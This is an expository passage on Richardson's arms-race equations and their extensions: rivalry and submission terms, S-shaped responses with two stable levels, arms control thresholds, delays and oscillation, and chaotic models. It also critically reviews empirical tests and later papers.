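If every increase in a country's military budget strengthens the officers and manufacturers who press for the next one, each side follows its own equation, dx/dt = 0.73x + a and dy/dt = 0.73y + b, where a and b are constants. Neither side responds to the other, yet adding the equations gives d(x + y)/dt = 0.73(x + y) + a + b, which is a straight line with a slope of 0.73.

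Alternatively, suppose both sides react only to a third power whose arms, z, grow at 0.73 per year. If dx/dt = pz and dy/dt = qz, the total is a constant plus a multiple of z, and its rate of growth is also a multiple of z. The points again lie on a line with slope 0.73. More years of data on the total, however accurate, could not distinguish these explanations from Richardson's.

Third parties mattered before 1914. Richardson's calculation leaves out Britain, Germany's main naval rival. Stevenson notes that between 1904 and 1911 Austria-Hungary was building Alpine fortifications and Adriatic battleships against Italy, its supposed ally. Some of the spending that Richardson counted as a threat to France and Russia was therefore a response to Britain or Italy.

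Separate figures for each side can help distinguish between the two explanations. If both budgets had grown from internal causes alone, and at the same rate, the gap between them should have kept widening at an accelerating pace. It did so until 1912 but narrowed in 1913, which internal growth does not explain. Neither explanation alone fits all five years.

Dieter Senghaas drew on studies of how individual weapons systems originated to argue that states arm mainly for internal reasons. In a 1990 survey that Smith cites, Nils Petter Gleditsch listed many alternatives to the idea that rivals simply react to each other, including domestic interest groups, authoritarian rule, technological pressure and long economic cycles.

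Stevenson's evidence on the years before 1914 mostly contradicts Senghaas. Army laws were expensive and took men away from their families and jobs, so they tended to be unpopular. Arms manufacturers were too weak to force up military orders without help, and most cared more about warships. Equipment probably made up less than a quarter of continental army budgets. Nationalist pressure grew, and the German Defence League reached 360,000 affiliated members, but Stevenson attributes the growth mainly to the diplomatic crises. He concludes that by 1913 governments were responding more to events abroad than to domestic pressure or new technology.

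Yet Stevenson also thinks the action-reaction model explains little by itself, because it doesn't account for how the spiral begins. Richardson's equations include a starting push, the grievances g and h, but take its size as given. Russia's recovery and the succession of crises explain more about why the race began around 1910 than the value of g does.

Defenders of the model usually say that it organises research. Smith points out that even much of the work on domestic causes began as an attempt to criticise Richardson. This is a reasonable case for continuing to use the equations, but making it means giving up the claim that made the 1909–13 graph exciting, because four points on a line cannot confirm equations that are only a framework for asking questions.

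### Later tests

Smith reports that most surveys of later research find only limited evidence that equations of this kind describe military spending or capability over time. Researchers found better evidence for India and Pakistan, where the estimated action-reaction relation between the two countries' inflation-adjusted military spending held fairly steady from 1962 to 1997. The relation seems to have broken down after 1997, around the time both countries went nuclear. This would be expected if budgets had stopped measuring what each side feared, though the timing alone does not prove it.

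Even the earlier relation depends on what researchers include. Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith (2009), in *Determining Military Expenditures*, call India and Pakistan one of the few cases with consistent evidence of a Richardson race. But they note that the apparent race disappeared when Oren (1994) used an approach based on the level of hostility between the two countries. Hostility may have driven both budgets, much as a third power could.

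Repeated studies have found no clear evidence of an arms race between Greece and Turkey, which look like an equally obvious pair. Dunne and colleagues also examined military spending as a share of national income in 136 countries from 1988 to 2003. They found that rivals' spending had a small effect, indistinguishable from zero, while spending by a wider group of neighbours and regional powers, friendly or not, had a clear positive effect. Countries may therefore copy their neighbours or respond to shared regional dangers, and either could look like a two-sided race to someone studying only two countries. These results are averages, so they cannot rule out a strong reaction between a particular pair.

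Beckmann, Gattke and Reimer (2015), in *The Boulding-Richardson Model Revisited*, used news reports instead of budgets to test the economist Kenneth Boulding's interpretation of x and y as hostility. They studied the 1998–2000 war between Ethiopia and Eritrea, together with the three years before and after it. A database of news events scored each country's actions toward the other from −10 to 10. They used the daily sum of these scores to measure how quickly hostility was changing, and the running total to measure its level.

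They then used a Granger causality test, which checks whether past values of one series help to predict another. Each country's accumulated score helped to predict its opponent's daily escalation before, during and after the war, as the defence coefficients require. But neither country's accumulated score helped to predict its own escalation in any period. The fatigue coefficients require this link because a side's own level is supposed to hold it back. The pattern of fighting did not fit the equations either. Escalation came in three sharp peaks that matched major campaigns, and its timing was also affected by the rainy season, which hampered motorised troops.

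Beckmann and colleagues repeat the analysis in their later critique and conclude that the data are inconsistent with the model. They acknowledge that the scores might measure hostility poorly, but think it more likely that the model does not fit. Any such test checks both the equations and the chosen measure, and this measure is obviously weak in one respect, because it counts a hostile act as heavily years later as on the day it happened. The accumulated scores also drift without returning to a fixed average, which can make ordinary causality tests unreliable. Beckmann and colleagues add that their criticism need not apply to arms races, which Richardson designed the equations to describe.

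## What happens when responses are not proportional?

If responses are not proportional, a race can end in ways that the linear equations rule out. One side can give way, spending can hit a ceiling, or the same two countries can have both a low and a high stable level of arms. Germany's sudden budget jump in 1913 is a good reason to consider such responses. Richardson tried two changes to his equations, one for rivalry and one for submission.

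### Rivalry

In the rivalry version, which always settles, each side reacts to the gap between the two arsenals:

dx/dt = K(y − x) − αx + g

dy/dt = L(x − y) − βy + h

According to *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, Richardson saw rivalry as the motive behind these equations and fear as the motive behind the original pair. A race under these equations settles even if only one side feels fatigue, whereas the original equations require both sides to feel it.

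The reason that rivalry alone never runs away is easiest to see if the sides are matched, with K = L and α = β. Adding the two equations gives

d(x + y)/dt = −α(x + y) + g + h

and K has disappeared. Whatever the side behind adds to catch up, the side ahead cuts to give up its lead, so the total follows the same path as if neither side had noticed the other. Besides Richardson's own objection that arms races do occur, it is hard to believe that a government would scrap weapons because it was ahead.

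The race always settles if both sides want parity, but it can run away if each wants even a small lead. Suppose each side wants 10 per cent more than its rival has, so that the first term becomes K(1.1y − x) for one side and K(1.1x − y) for the other. The total then runs away if 0.1K is greater than α.

### Submission

Governments build arms in peacetime to overawe possible enemies, Richardson argued in his 1951 note in *Nature*, so an account of their motives has to include submission. But the same arms also provoke those enemies into defending themselves. He combined the two effects in a pair of equations that he had first published in 1939, which have the form

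dx/dt = ky[1 − σ(y − x)] − αx + g

dy/dt = lx[1 − ρ(x − y)] − βy + h

The new constants σ and ρ measure each side's submissiveness. When the two sides are level, both brackets equal 1 and the equations are the same as before. A side that falls behind responds less to each unit its rival holds. If σ is 0.02, the first side stops responding altogether when it is 50 units behind, and if it falls further behind, its rival's arms make it cut its own. The bracket for the side that is ahead is greater than 1, so that side responds more strongly to each unit its rival holds.

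To see how a race can end with one side giving way, suppose the two sides have the same coefficients and the same grievance g. Adding and subtracting the equations gives

d(x + y)/dt = (k − α)(x + y) − kσ(x − y)² + 2g

d(x − y)/dt = [kσ(x + y) − (k + α)](x − y)

In the original equations, the gap between matched sides always closes. The second line changes this, so the gap closes only while the total is below (k + α)/(kσ). Above that total, even a tiny gap widens, and as it widens, the squared term in the first line pulls the total down.

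In this example, k = l = 0.5 and α = β = 0.6 per year, both grievances are 10, and σ = ρ = 0.02. Without submissiveness, both sides would settle at 100. With it, any gap between them widens once their total passes 110, so they cannot stay level at 100 each and instead settle at 70 and 40. At those levels, the stronger side's response is 0.5 × 40 × 1.6 = 32 a year, which together with its grievance offsets its fatigue of 42. The weaker side's response is 0.5 × 70 × 0.4 = 14 a year, which together with its grievance offsets its fatigue of 24.

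The change can come suddenly. If the first side starts with one unit of arms and the second with none, they look evenly matched for more than twenty years. Then the second side cuts its arms from over 80 units to under 10 in about four years, while the first peaks at about 108 and then cuts back too. Both swing up and down for decades before they settle at 70 and 40. The only difference between the two sides was the one unit at the start, though an observer might look for a more dramatic cause of the collapse.

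That race would have settled anyway. If k is greater than α, so that the original equations give a runaway race, the unequal equilibrium is unstable too, and the swings grow until the weaker side has disarmed completely. The stronger side's arms then shrink toward their base level, g/α. Unless that level is enough to intimidate the weaker side, the weaker side eventually begins to rearm. So the answer to the question in Richardson's title, *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?*, is yes in these equations, but the peace may not last. The equations also assume that a side far enough behind will submit, but a real one might fight before it fell further behind.

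### A ceiling on the response

No government can keep responding in proportion forever, because its budget is limited. The simplest way to include this limit is to replace ky with a response that rises with y but flattens out. If the slope of the response only falls as y rises, two aggrieved countries still have exactly one equilibrium, which is stable. A race that would have run away instead levels off at a high level of arms.

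A ceiling on military spending also leaves only one realistic equilibrium in the model from *Nonlinear economic growth dynamics in the context of a military arms race* (Metz and Viorel, 2020). Each country's military spending rises with its insecurity, up to a fixed share of its capital, and uses up resources that its economy needs for growth. In their example, one country's technology coefficient is 20 per cent higher than its rival's, and it ends up with 2.2 times as much capital per worker. Metz and Viorel stress that this exceeds the technology gap, although their equations still give a ratio of 1.3 with no military spending. The race widens the gap by reducing the weaker economy's capital by about two-thirds and the stronger one's by just under half.

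Two aggrieved countries can have more than one stable level if the response starts slowly, steepens, and then flattens. A government might behave this way if it regarded a small foreign army as harmless, took a medium-sized one seriously and ran out of money to match a large one. As an invented example, let

dx/dt = 100y²/(3600 + y²) − x + 10

dy/dt = 100x²/(3600 + x²) − y + 10

Each side has a fatigue coefficient of 1 per year and a grievance of 10, and its response cannot exceed 100 a year. Setting dx/dt to zero gives the first side's reaction line, x = 10 + 100y²/(3600 + y²).

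| Arms the rival holds | Arms this side wants |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 10 | 13 |
| 20 | 20 |
| 30 | 30 |
| 40 | 41 |
| 60 | 60 |
| 80 | 74 |
| 100 | 84 |

On a graph, each reaction line is a stretched S, and the two are mirror images across the diagonal where x equals y. They cross three times, at 20, 30 and 60 units each. If both sides hold 40, each wants 41, so both add arms until they reach 60. If both hold 80, each wants only 74, so both cut back to 60. If both hold between 20 and 30, each wants slightly less than it has, so both drift down to 20. The levels 20 and 60 are therefore stable, and 30 is the threshold between them.

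Two rivals that start with 28 units of arms each end with 20 each, while two that start with 32 each end with 60 each. In both cases, each side's arms change slowly at first, by no more than about 0.15 units a year. If the rivals start at unequal levels, the threshold between the two outcomes is a downward-sloping curve through the point where both hold 30.

A temporary change in grievance can now have a permanent effect. Suppose both sides are at 20 and both grievances rise from 10 to 11. A rise of little more than 0.2 is enough to lift the reaction lines until their lower two crossings vanish. With the low equilibrium gone, both sides start to climb toward 65, passing 30 after about twelve years. If the grievances return to 10 after ten years, both sides go back to 20. If the grievances return after fifteen, both sides continue up to 60 and stay there. To bring arms down through grievances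 alone, both grievances would have to fall below about 9 and stay there until arms dropped past the threshold.

In the linear equations, a temporary grievance has no lasting effect on a stable race. If responses are S-shaped, however, two countries with identical coefficients and grievances can both hold 20 units or both hold 60, depending only on their history.

### Increasing returns and the "Richardson paradigm"

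The way weapons are made may also create two stable levels. Brito and Intriligator (1999), in *Increasing returns to scale and the arms race*, argued that modern weapons depend more and more on electronics, computers and software, which gives their production increasing returns to scale. This means that doubling the resources more than doubles the output. With software, for example, the first copy may be very expensive to produce, while the next costs almost nothing.

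In Richardson's equations, fatigue is αx, so each extra unit of arms adds the same burden as the one before. With increasing returns, each extra unit costs less and adds less burden, so a side with a large arsenal can respond to its rival relatively cheaply. This can make the reaction line steep in the middle, while budget limits flatten it at the top, giving the same S shape as before.

Brito and Intriligator concluded that there could be several stable equilibria and that both sides would be better off at a lower one. They also noted that rivals might specialise and even trade weapons with each other, and that a third country might sell to both. They thought the Richardson model could not account for some of these features of modern arms races and that a new paradigm should replace it. Smith adds that increasing returns also strengthen whoever already dominates a technology, which gives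 weaker actors a reason to choose a different one, such as terrorist attacks.

Increasing returns are incompatible with the Richardson paradigm if that means two straight reaction lines that cross at most once. But Smith notes that some economists call any equations for action and reaction a Richardson model, and he counts Intriligator's own earlier work as an example. In this looser sense, the new theory is still a Richardson model. Several equilibria are also not evidence of increasing returns, because the invented example produced two stable levels without any assumption about how weapons are made.

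Brito and Intriligator add the claim that both sides are better off at the lower level. That claim requires an account of what governments want, which Richardson's equations do not contain.

### What arms control could do

A treaty that cuts weapons without changing the coefficients or grievances has no permanent effect in a linear race that settles, but it can have one in a system with two stable levels. If the two countries at 60 agree to cut to 25 each, they drift down to 20 and stay there even if the treaty then lapses.

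But the cut has to be large enough to last. If the same two countries cut to 35 each, scrapping more than 40 per cent of their arms, they will still gradually climb back to 60. Each adds only about 0.4 units a year at first, so the treaty would look like a success for some years. One country also cannot make the change alone. If one side scraps everything while the other still holds 60, the disarmed side rearms faster than the other cuts, and both return to 60.

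Negotiators would therefore need to know roughly where the threshold is. They could not learn this from budgets that had stayed close to 60, because those would show only the part of the reaction line near 60. A cautious treaty would set its target well below the best estimate of the threshold, which would also leave some room for later accidents.

Šiljak (1976), in *Competitive Analysis of the Arms Race*, proposed a model in which arms control is even easier. Following Caspary's earlier critique of Richardson, he assumed that countries care only about the relative sizes of their arsenals, so doubling every arsenal leaves each country's rate of change the same. The proportions between the arsenals settle, but the overall level can be anything. Once the proportions have settled, an agreement to halve every arsenal would need no further enforcement, and an accident that doubled them all would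 be just as permanent. Real governments probably care about both relative and absolute levels, if only because they have to pay for the weapons.

### Hostility that changes

So far, the grievances have stayed constant unless something outside the equations changed them. Martynyuk, Stamov and Stamova (2025), in *Novel estimates of the impact of hostility on the equilibrium stability*, replaced them with hostility terms that can vary with time and with both sides' arms:

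dx/dt = k(t)y − α(t)x + g(t, x, y)

dy/dt = l(t)x − β(t)y + h(t, x, y)

The defence and fatigue coefficients can also change over time. The three mathematicians attribute hostility largely to the media's influence on public opinion and assume that it has an upper limit, no matter how large the arsenals become.

They first set hostility to zero and proved that any arms then die away if α(t) stays above some positive number and αβ stays greater than (k + l)² by at least a fixed margin. This condition is not necessary. The earlier stable race, with k = 0.3, l = 0.2, α = 0.4 and β = 0.5, does not meet it, because αβ is 0.20 and (k + l)² is 0.25. If the coefficients are constant, αβ only has to exceed kl, which is never more than a quarter of (k + l)². The stricter condition is useful because it also works when the coefficients vary, but the same method of proof works if 4αβ, rather than αβ, stays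 greater than (k + l)² by a fixed margin.

Martynyuk and colleagues then restored the hostility terms. If arms would die away without hostility, then small starting arsenals and weak enough hostility keep both sides' arms small. The result covers only small disturbances, but if the coefficients are constant and αβ is greater than kl, a limit on hostility also limits the arms race. In the stable example, suppose hostility never exceeds 7 on either side, however it varies. Neither side then adds arms faster than it would under a constant hostility of 7, so in the long run their arms cannot stay above 40 and 30, the levels at which they would settle under that constant hostility. If kl is greater than αβ, the limit on hostility does not help, because the sides' reactions to each other's arms are enough to drive the race.

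Whether a race runs away depends on how fast hostility grows with the other side's arms, not only on whether hostility has a limit. In *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, Faria and Martynyuk (2026) study a related model with a delay in each side's response and claim that unlimited propaganda must lead to exponential growth toward war, but this does not follow. Suppose that in the stable example the first side's hostility is 7 plus a tenth of its rival's arms. This hostility has no upper limit, but it only raises k from 0.3 to 0.4. The product kl is then 0.08, still well below 0.20, and the race settles at 52.5 and 35.

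### What the linear condition still decides

Richardson's stability condition is still useful when the reaction lines are curved, because a short enough piece of a smooth curve is almost straight. Near an equilibrium, we can treat the slopes of the responses as local defence and fatigue coefficients and apply the condition to them. Faria and Martynyuk do this for their model by splitting each response at the equilibrium into a linear part and a remainder that is negligible for small disturbances.

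For the S-shaped example, the local defence coefficients are the same for both sides, and αβ is always 1.

| Equilibrium level for each side | Local k and l | kl | Effect of a small disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.81 | Dies away |
| 30 | 1.07 | 1.14 | Usually grows, until both sides reach 20 or 60 |
| 60 | 0.83 | 0.69 | Dies away |

Curved responses require one extra check for stability. In the original equations the fatigue coefficients are positive, so αβ > kl is enough. With curved responses, a local fatigue coefficient can be negative, because a submissive side may respond more strongly as its own arsenal grows and it feels less overawed. The sum of the two local fatigue coefficients must then be positive too. In the runaway race with submission, the unequal equilibrium satisfies αβ > kl but fails this second condition, so the swings around it grow.

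The local condition does not show how far the two sides can be pushed from an equilibrium and still return, or where they will go if they don't. At 30 units each, the calculated growth rate is positive, as in a runaway race, but the growth ends at 60. At 20 units each, the equilibrium is stable by the same calculation, but anything that lifts both sides above 30 takes them to 60. An analyst whose data all came from years when both sides held about 20 units would fit straight reaction lines with a slope of 0.9. Because those lines cross only once, the analyst would conclude that any increase in arms, however large, would eventually reverse itself.

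## Can delays make a race oscillate or become chaotic?

Some delays can make a race oscillate, but others only slow it down. A race that would settle without delays still settles if each side responds late to its rival's arms, however long the delay. If each side also responds late to the burden of its own arms, the race can oscillate. A race can become chaotic only if responses are nonlinear and there is also a delay, a budget cycle or some other complication.

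### A late response to the rival

Suppose each side needs τ years to find out what its rival has and to get a response through its ministries and factories, but feels the burden of its own arms at once:

dx/dt = ky(t − τ) − αx + g

dy/dt = lx(t − τ) − βy + h

Here y(t − τ) is the second side's arms τ years ago. At an equilibrium arms are constant, so old information is as good as new and the equilibrium does not move. To test its stability, look again for a disturbance that grows or shrinks at a constant rate λ. Such a disturbance was e^(−λτ) times its present size τ years ago, so the earlier condition (λ + α)(λ + β) = kl becomes

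(λ + α)(λ + β) = kl·e^(−2λτ)

The rate λ can now be complex, with a real part that is the growth rate and an imaginary part that gives the speed of any swings. If a disturbance did not die away, the real part of λ would be zero or positive. The magnitudes of λ + α and λ + β would then be at least α and β, so the left side would have magnitude at least αβ. The exponential would have magnitude at most 1, so the right side would have magnitude at most kl. If αβ is greater than kl, the two sides cannot be equal, so every disturbance dies away whatever the delay.

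The chain of responses described earlier leads to the same conclusion. In the stable example, with k = 0.3, l = 0.2, α = 0.4 and β = 0.5, each round of additions is 0.3 times the last. A delay lengthens the time between rounds but does not make them larger. With a two-year delay, a disturbance to the general level of arms takes 5.4 years to halve instead of 3.5.

A late response does not stop a runaway race either. In the earlier runaway example, a two-year delay lengthens the eventual doubling time from seven years to about fourteen.

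### A late burden

A government may also be slow to feel the cost of its own arms. It signs a contract for ships this year, but the bills for building, crewing and repairing them arrive over the following years. If this delay is the same as the delay in responding to the rival, the equations become

dx/dt = ky(t − τ) − αx(t − τ) + g

dy/dt = lx(t − τ) − βy(t − τ) + h

In the stable example without a delay, an imbalance between the two sides shrinks at 0.7 per year, and a disturbance to the general level of arms at 0.2. If u is the size of the imbalance, it now follows

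du/dt = −0.7u(t − τ)

Each side responds to the imbalance that existed τ years ago. If the delay is long enough, both keep correcting after the imbalance has gone and create a new one in the opposite direction.

The swings stop dying away when the delay reaches a quarter of a cycle. If u = cos(0.7t), its rate of change is −0.7 sin(0.7t). When 0.7τ equals π/2, u(t − τ) is sin(0.7t), so u satisfies the equation exactly and the swings go on forever at the same size. The critical delay is therefore π/2 divided by 0.7, or about 2.24 years.

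| Delay in years | What happens to an imbalance in the stable example |
|---|---|
| Less than 0.53 | Dies away without repeated swings |
| Between 0.53 and 2.24 | Swings back and forth, but less each time |
| 2.24 | Swings forever at the same size, once every nine years |
| 3 | Swings more than double in size with each eleven-year cycle |
| 5 | Swings grow sevenfold with each seventeen-year cycle |

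A disturbance to the general level of arms is much less sensitive to delay and becomes unstable only when the delay passes 7.85 years. As the delay grows, the first lasting swings therefore appear in the balance between the two countries. One arms while the other disarms, and they switch roles every four and a half years.

These swings depend more on self-control than on rivalry. If neither side reacted to the other (k = l = 0), the second side would still start to swing once its delay passed (π/2)/0.5, or 3.14 years. Rivalry only shortens this critical delay, to 2.24 years.

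Stronger fatigue makes an undelayed race safer, but it also shortens the critical delay. If both fatigue coefficients double, the two sides settle at about 12 and 9 units instead of 40 and 30, but the critical delay falls from 2.24 years to 1.35. A treaty that made weapons more burdensome could therefore lower both sides' arms levels but also make them oscillate, if the governments took two years to notice the burden.

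The pattern changes if governments watch their rivals closely but notice their own costs late. Suppose the matched budgets head for 100, with defence coefficients of 0.1 and fatigue coefficients of 0.2, and only the response to costs is delayed. Swings stop dying out once the delay reaches about six years, and both budgets then rise and fall together over a 36-year cycle. This looks more like what people usually mean by an arms race followed by détente.

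### Budgets fixed for several years

A government that makes decisions only at intervals is also acting on old information by the end of each interval. Suppose both sides in the stable example look at the two arsenals every T years and then build up or cut at a fixed rate until the next review. For the first side,

x(next review) = x + T(ky − αx + g)

An imbalance is multiplied by 1 − 0.7T from one review to the next. The imbalance shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, so T must be less than 2/0.7, or about 2.86 years.

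With annual reviews the multiplier is 0.3 and the imbalance quickly disappears. With reviews every three years the multiplier is −1.1, so the imbalance reverses and grows by a tenth at each review. If both countries committed to five-year plans, the multiplier would be −2.5 and one of them would soon reach zero arms.

The same arithmetic can mislead an analyst who calculates a path for the original equations in three-year steps. The calculation will show growing swings, although the equations themselves have none. The swings could describe a real arms race only if governments actually make decisions every three years.

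### Hill's critical delay and its correction

Walter Hill, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was perhaps the first to put a delay into Richardson's equations. Hill's 1978 model, as Faria and Martynyuk print it in *A Time Lagged Arms Race Model*, delays both a side's response to its rival and the effect of its own burden, so it is the version in which a delay can cause instability.

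Hill gave conditions for the two sides to return to equilibrium, but Faria and Martynyuk show that these allow delays three times too long. In the stable example, his conditions allow any delay up to 6.7 years. But the cosine above no longer dies away once the delay reaches 2.24 years, and at five years, which his conditions also allow, each swing is seven times as large as the last. Faria and Martynyuk call this a minor mistake, and the slip in the algebra is small, but it would matter a good deal to anyone who relied on the result.

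Their own condition, in the notation used here, is that the equilibrium is stable if αβ is greater than kl and the delay is less than

τ* = π/[4(αβ − kl)] × [(α + β) − √((α − β)² + 4kl)]

With the coefficients of the stable example, the critical delay is 0.4π/0.56, or 2.24 years. The formula equals π/2 divided by the faster of the two undelayed decay rates. The paper also proves that once the equilibrium has lost stability, a longer delay never restores it.

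Faria and Martynyuk leave open whether more aggressive countries, with higher k and l, have less time to think. Their formula implies that they do, because the faster decay rate rises with k and l, which lowers the critical delay. The critical delay also falls as α and β rise, so more cautious countries have less time too, provided that their caution takes effect after a delay.

For coefficients that vary over time, they prove that a stricter condition guarantees that arms die away when there is no hostility. The condition is that τ(α + k) + k/α and τ(β + l) + l/β both stay below 1 by some margin. In the stable example, this allows a delay of only 0.36 years, about a sixth of the true limit, so a delay that breaks the condition may still be harmless.

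### The start of a lasting cycle

In the linear equations, swings past the critical delay grow forever, which real arsenals cannot do. Faria and Martynyuk add nonlinear hostility terms, which also respond late, and ask what happens when the delay is close to τ*. Mathematicians call the appearance of a cycle at such a threshold a Hopf bifurcation. If r is the size of the swings, then for small swings

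dr/dt ≈ K₁(τ − τ*)r + K₂r³

They prove that K₁ is always positive, so small swings grow once the delay passes τ*. K₂ depends on how the hostility terms curve, and its sign determines which of two outcomes follows.

If K₂ is negative, the second term limits the swings. When the delay is just past the critical delay τ*, the two sides settle into a lasting cycle whose size grows with the square root of the excess delay. For example, a delay four weeks longer than τ* gives swings twice as large as a delay one week longer.

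If K₂ is positive, the second term makes large swings grow faster, and no small cycle exists past the critical delay τ* for the two sides to settle into. Even before the delay reaches τ*, a large enough disturbance can keep the two sides from returning to an equilibrium that is still stable against small ones.

The proof assumes that the hostility terms have no squared part near the equilibrium, only a cubic one. This is a strong restriction, because a response that flattens out as the rival's arms grow will usually have a squared part. Faria and Martynyuk say the same method could handle a squared part with longer calculations.

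They interpret a negative K₂ as a chronic arms race, in which countries go from growing power to fatigue and détente and then to new fear, and a positive K₂ as a powder keg, which any accident could set off. They argue that K₂ will probably be negative if people tire of hatred once arsenals are huge, and that it will be positive if more missiles bring ever more hatred. Their formula gives these signs if each side's hostility depends on its rival's arms, but the opposite signs if it depends on the side's own arms.

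The story of fear and détente fits their mathematics less well, because in that story both countries tire together. In Faria and Martynyuk's numerical example, the two countries move in opposite directions at the first threshold, and the second moves only a sixth as far as the first. When the response to the rival and the burden of arms are both delayed, the countries always move in opposite directions in the first cycle. For them to grow fearful and tire together, the delays would have to be arranged differently, for example with a delayed burden and a prompt response to the rival.

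The powder keg comparison also goes beyond what was proved. A positive K₂ means that the swings leave the neighbourhood of the equilibrium, but the theorem does not establish whether they then settle into a larger cycle, reach another equilibrium or do something else.

Faria and Martynyuk prove that, past a certain delay, arms do not return to one particular equilibrium. This is weaker than their conclusion that there is a reaction time "beyond which peace is impossible, even if both sides desire it", because that equilibrium could be heavily armed and the swings around it could be small. They are right that goodwill alone does not help, since neither g nor h appears in the formula for τ*. But governments that wanted calm could react less sharply to each other, which would raise the critical delay, or review their own spending sooner.

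### Grievances with a memory

Real governments do not respond to a single moment τ years ago. They remember many years, and usually recent ones best. Varma, in *Effect of Grievance on the Dynamics of Arms Race*, replaced Richardson's constant grievances with fading memories of the rival's past arms:

dx/dt = ky − αx + k₁g, where dg/dt = a(y − g)

dy/dt = lx − βy + l₁h, where dh/dt = b(x − h)

The first side's grievance g keeps moving toward its rival's present arms, y, at a speed set by a. If a is large, the first side soon forgets the past and g nearly equals y. If a is close to zero, g hardly changes, as in Richardson's equations. The constants k₁ and l₁ measure how strongly each side acts on its memories.

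For any positive a and b, arms and grievances both die away if αβ is greater than (k + k₁)(l + l₁). This condition doesn't depend on a or b, so a long memory is no more dangerous than a short one of the same strength. In the stable example, the race runs away once k₁ and l₁ both exceed 0.2, whether the memories fade over one year or fifty.

The length of the memory affects only the speed of the race. If k₁ and l₁ are both 0.3 and memories fade immediately, the race eventually doubles every seven years, as in the earlier runaway example. If memories fade at 5 per cent a year, it doubles every 37 years.

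Varma describes the solutions as containing both damped and undamped oscillations. But when the two sides have the same coefficients, his formulas allow oscillations only in the gap between the sides, and these always fade. In his numerical example, they shrink by a factor of more than 100,000 in a single cycle, so nobody would notice them.

That example also lies exactly on the border between settling and running away, because αβ and (k + k₁)(l + l₁) are both 4. The two countries' final levels therefore depend on where they started. From one start both approach 0.97, and from another both approach 0.78. With slightly stronger memories both levels would have grown forever, and with slightly weaker ones both would have gone to zero.

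### What chaos requires

A chaotic system follows fixed rules and stays within limits, but two almost identical starting points soon lead to very different paths. The starting point fully determines the system's future, but nobody can measure it exactly, so forecasts fail before long. Researchers measure this sensitivity with a Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which two neighbouring paths separate. A system that stays within limits and has a positive exponent is chaotic.

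Linear equations cannot behave like this. Neither can any two smooth differential equations for x and y, even nonlinear ones, if they have no delay and their rules don't depend on the date. In such equations the current arms levels determine both rates of change, so only one path can pass through each point on a graph of x against y. A path that returned to an earlier point would repeat itself forever. Because paths on this flat graph cannot cross, Henri Poincaré and Ivar Bendixson were able to prove that any path that stays within limits must approach an equilibrium, a repeating loop, or a set of equilibria and the paths that link them.

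If each side always responds to an increase in its rival's arms by increasing its own, even a repeating cycle is impossible. That rules out cycles for the S-shaped responses with two stable levels. The submission model could produce its long swings only because a side that fell far enough behind responded to its rival's arms by cutting its own.

Several changes to the model remove the obstacle. A third variable lets paths pass over and under one another. Yearly budgets let arms levels jump from point to point instead of following a continuous path. With a delay, the future depends on arms levels over the past τ years, not just on present levels. When responses are nonlinear, each of these changes makes chaos possible but not certain. For example, Faria and Martynyuk's theorem about delays establishes the existence of cycles but not of chaos.

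### Saperstein's map

The physicist Alvin Saperstein brought chaos into the study of arms races in 1984. Jürgen Scheffran, in a chapter of the volume edited by Gleditsch, describes the model as a pair of quadratic equations that work in yearly steps. The two variables are the fractions of their available resources that the two countries spend on arms. The simplest pair of this kind is

x(next year) = 4a·y(1 − y)

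y(next year) = 4b·x(1 − x)

where a and b lie between 0 and 1. Each country spends more as its rival's share rises toward a half, and less as that share rises further. If a equals b and the countries start level, both follow the logistic map, a standard example that Faber (1995), in *Chaos theory and social science*, uses to introduce chaos. The shares settle if a is below 0.75. Above that they alternate between two values, then four, then eight, and chaos first appears when a reaches about 0.89.

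The table shows the share each country spends when a and b are both 1, for two starting points that differ by a tenth of a percentage point.

| Year | Both start at 30.0% | Both start at 30.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53.8% | 53.3% |
| 4 | 2.2% | 1.8% |
| 6 | 32.1% | 25.8% |
| 8 | 44.8% | 71.9% |
| 10 | 4.3% | 62.0% |

The two forecasts stay close for about five years and are useless after eight.

This shows that simple rules can make outcomes unpredictable, but it describes governments poorly. Between the third and fourth years of the first path, both countries cut military spending from 99 per cent of their resources to 2 per cent. If "resources" means national income, two matched countries that hold spending steady at 3 per cent have an a of about 0.26, far below the chaotic range.

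The chaos also depends on the assumption that a country spends less when its rival spends very heavily. If each country always raised its spending share in response to a rise in its rival's, both would end up steady or alternating between two levels. The assumption needs evidence that governments respond this way, although an exhausted rival might conceivably be less of a threat.

### Later chaotic models

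Grossmann and Mayer-Kress (1989), in *Chaos in the international arms race*, stayed closer to Richardson. Scheffran says their yearly equations keep the defence and fatigue coefficients and the grievances, and add a term that restrains spending as it nears an upper limit on cost. The things that can provoke chaos in this model include hectic responses, overshooting and slow processing of information, which are faults that real governments have.

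Hill (1992), in *Deterministic Quasi-Periodic Behavior of An Arms Race Model*, proposed three models of increasing complexity and described the last as chaotic. He warned that decision makers might find it hard to diagnose or control such a race when the coefficients are large. However, the quasi-periodic behaviour in his title is different from chaos. Quasi-periodic motion never repeats exactly because it combines cycles that never quite line up, but neighbouring paths stay close together, so long forecasts remain possible.

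Chaos may also depend on how evenly matched the rivals are. In *Complex dynamics and control of arms race*, Feichtinger, Behrens and Prskawetz (1997) studied two rivals with different nonlinear strategies in a Richardson-type model with discrete time steps. They found complicated behaviour only when neither nation had an absolute advantage in both its level of arms and its ability to keep paying for them. They calculated Lyapunov exponents to test for chaos, which gives good evidence about the model but doesn't show whether any real pair of countries follows it.

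They then stabilised the race with a method that the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke had developed for chaotic systems. The method keeps the system near a chosen equilibrium or cycle by making small, well-timed changes to a coefficient. Small changes are enough because chaotic systems are so sensitive. But a government trying this would need accurate, current knowledge of both arsenals and of the rules both sides follow.

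Masaki Tomochi and Mitsuo Kono of Chuo University in Tokyo added three factors to Richardson's equations in 1998. According to Physics World's *Chaos and the arms race* (1998), personal enmity promotes armament in their model, deterrence restrains it, and a large difference in arms encourages irrational action. Slow responses to crises make the model's behaviour more chaotic. Tomochi and Kono thought this matched the real world better, since small and isolated countries such as Serbia took more hazardous actions. Serbia is an example chosen after the event, so it cannot show that the model predicts anything. Physics World also contrasts the model with a Richardson race that can end only in bankruptcy or war, but Richardson's equations also allow races that settle.

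### From chaos to war

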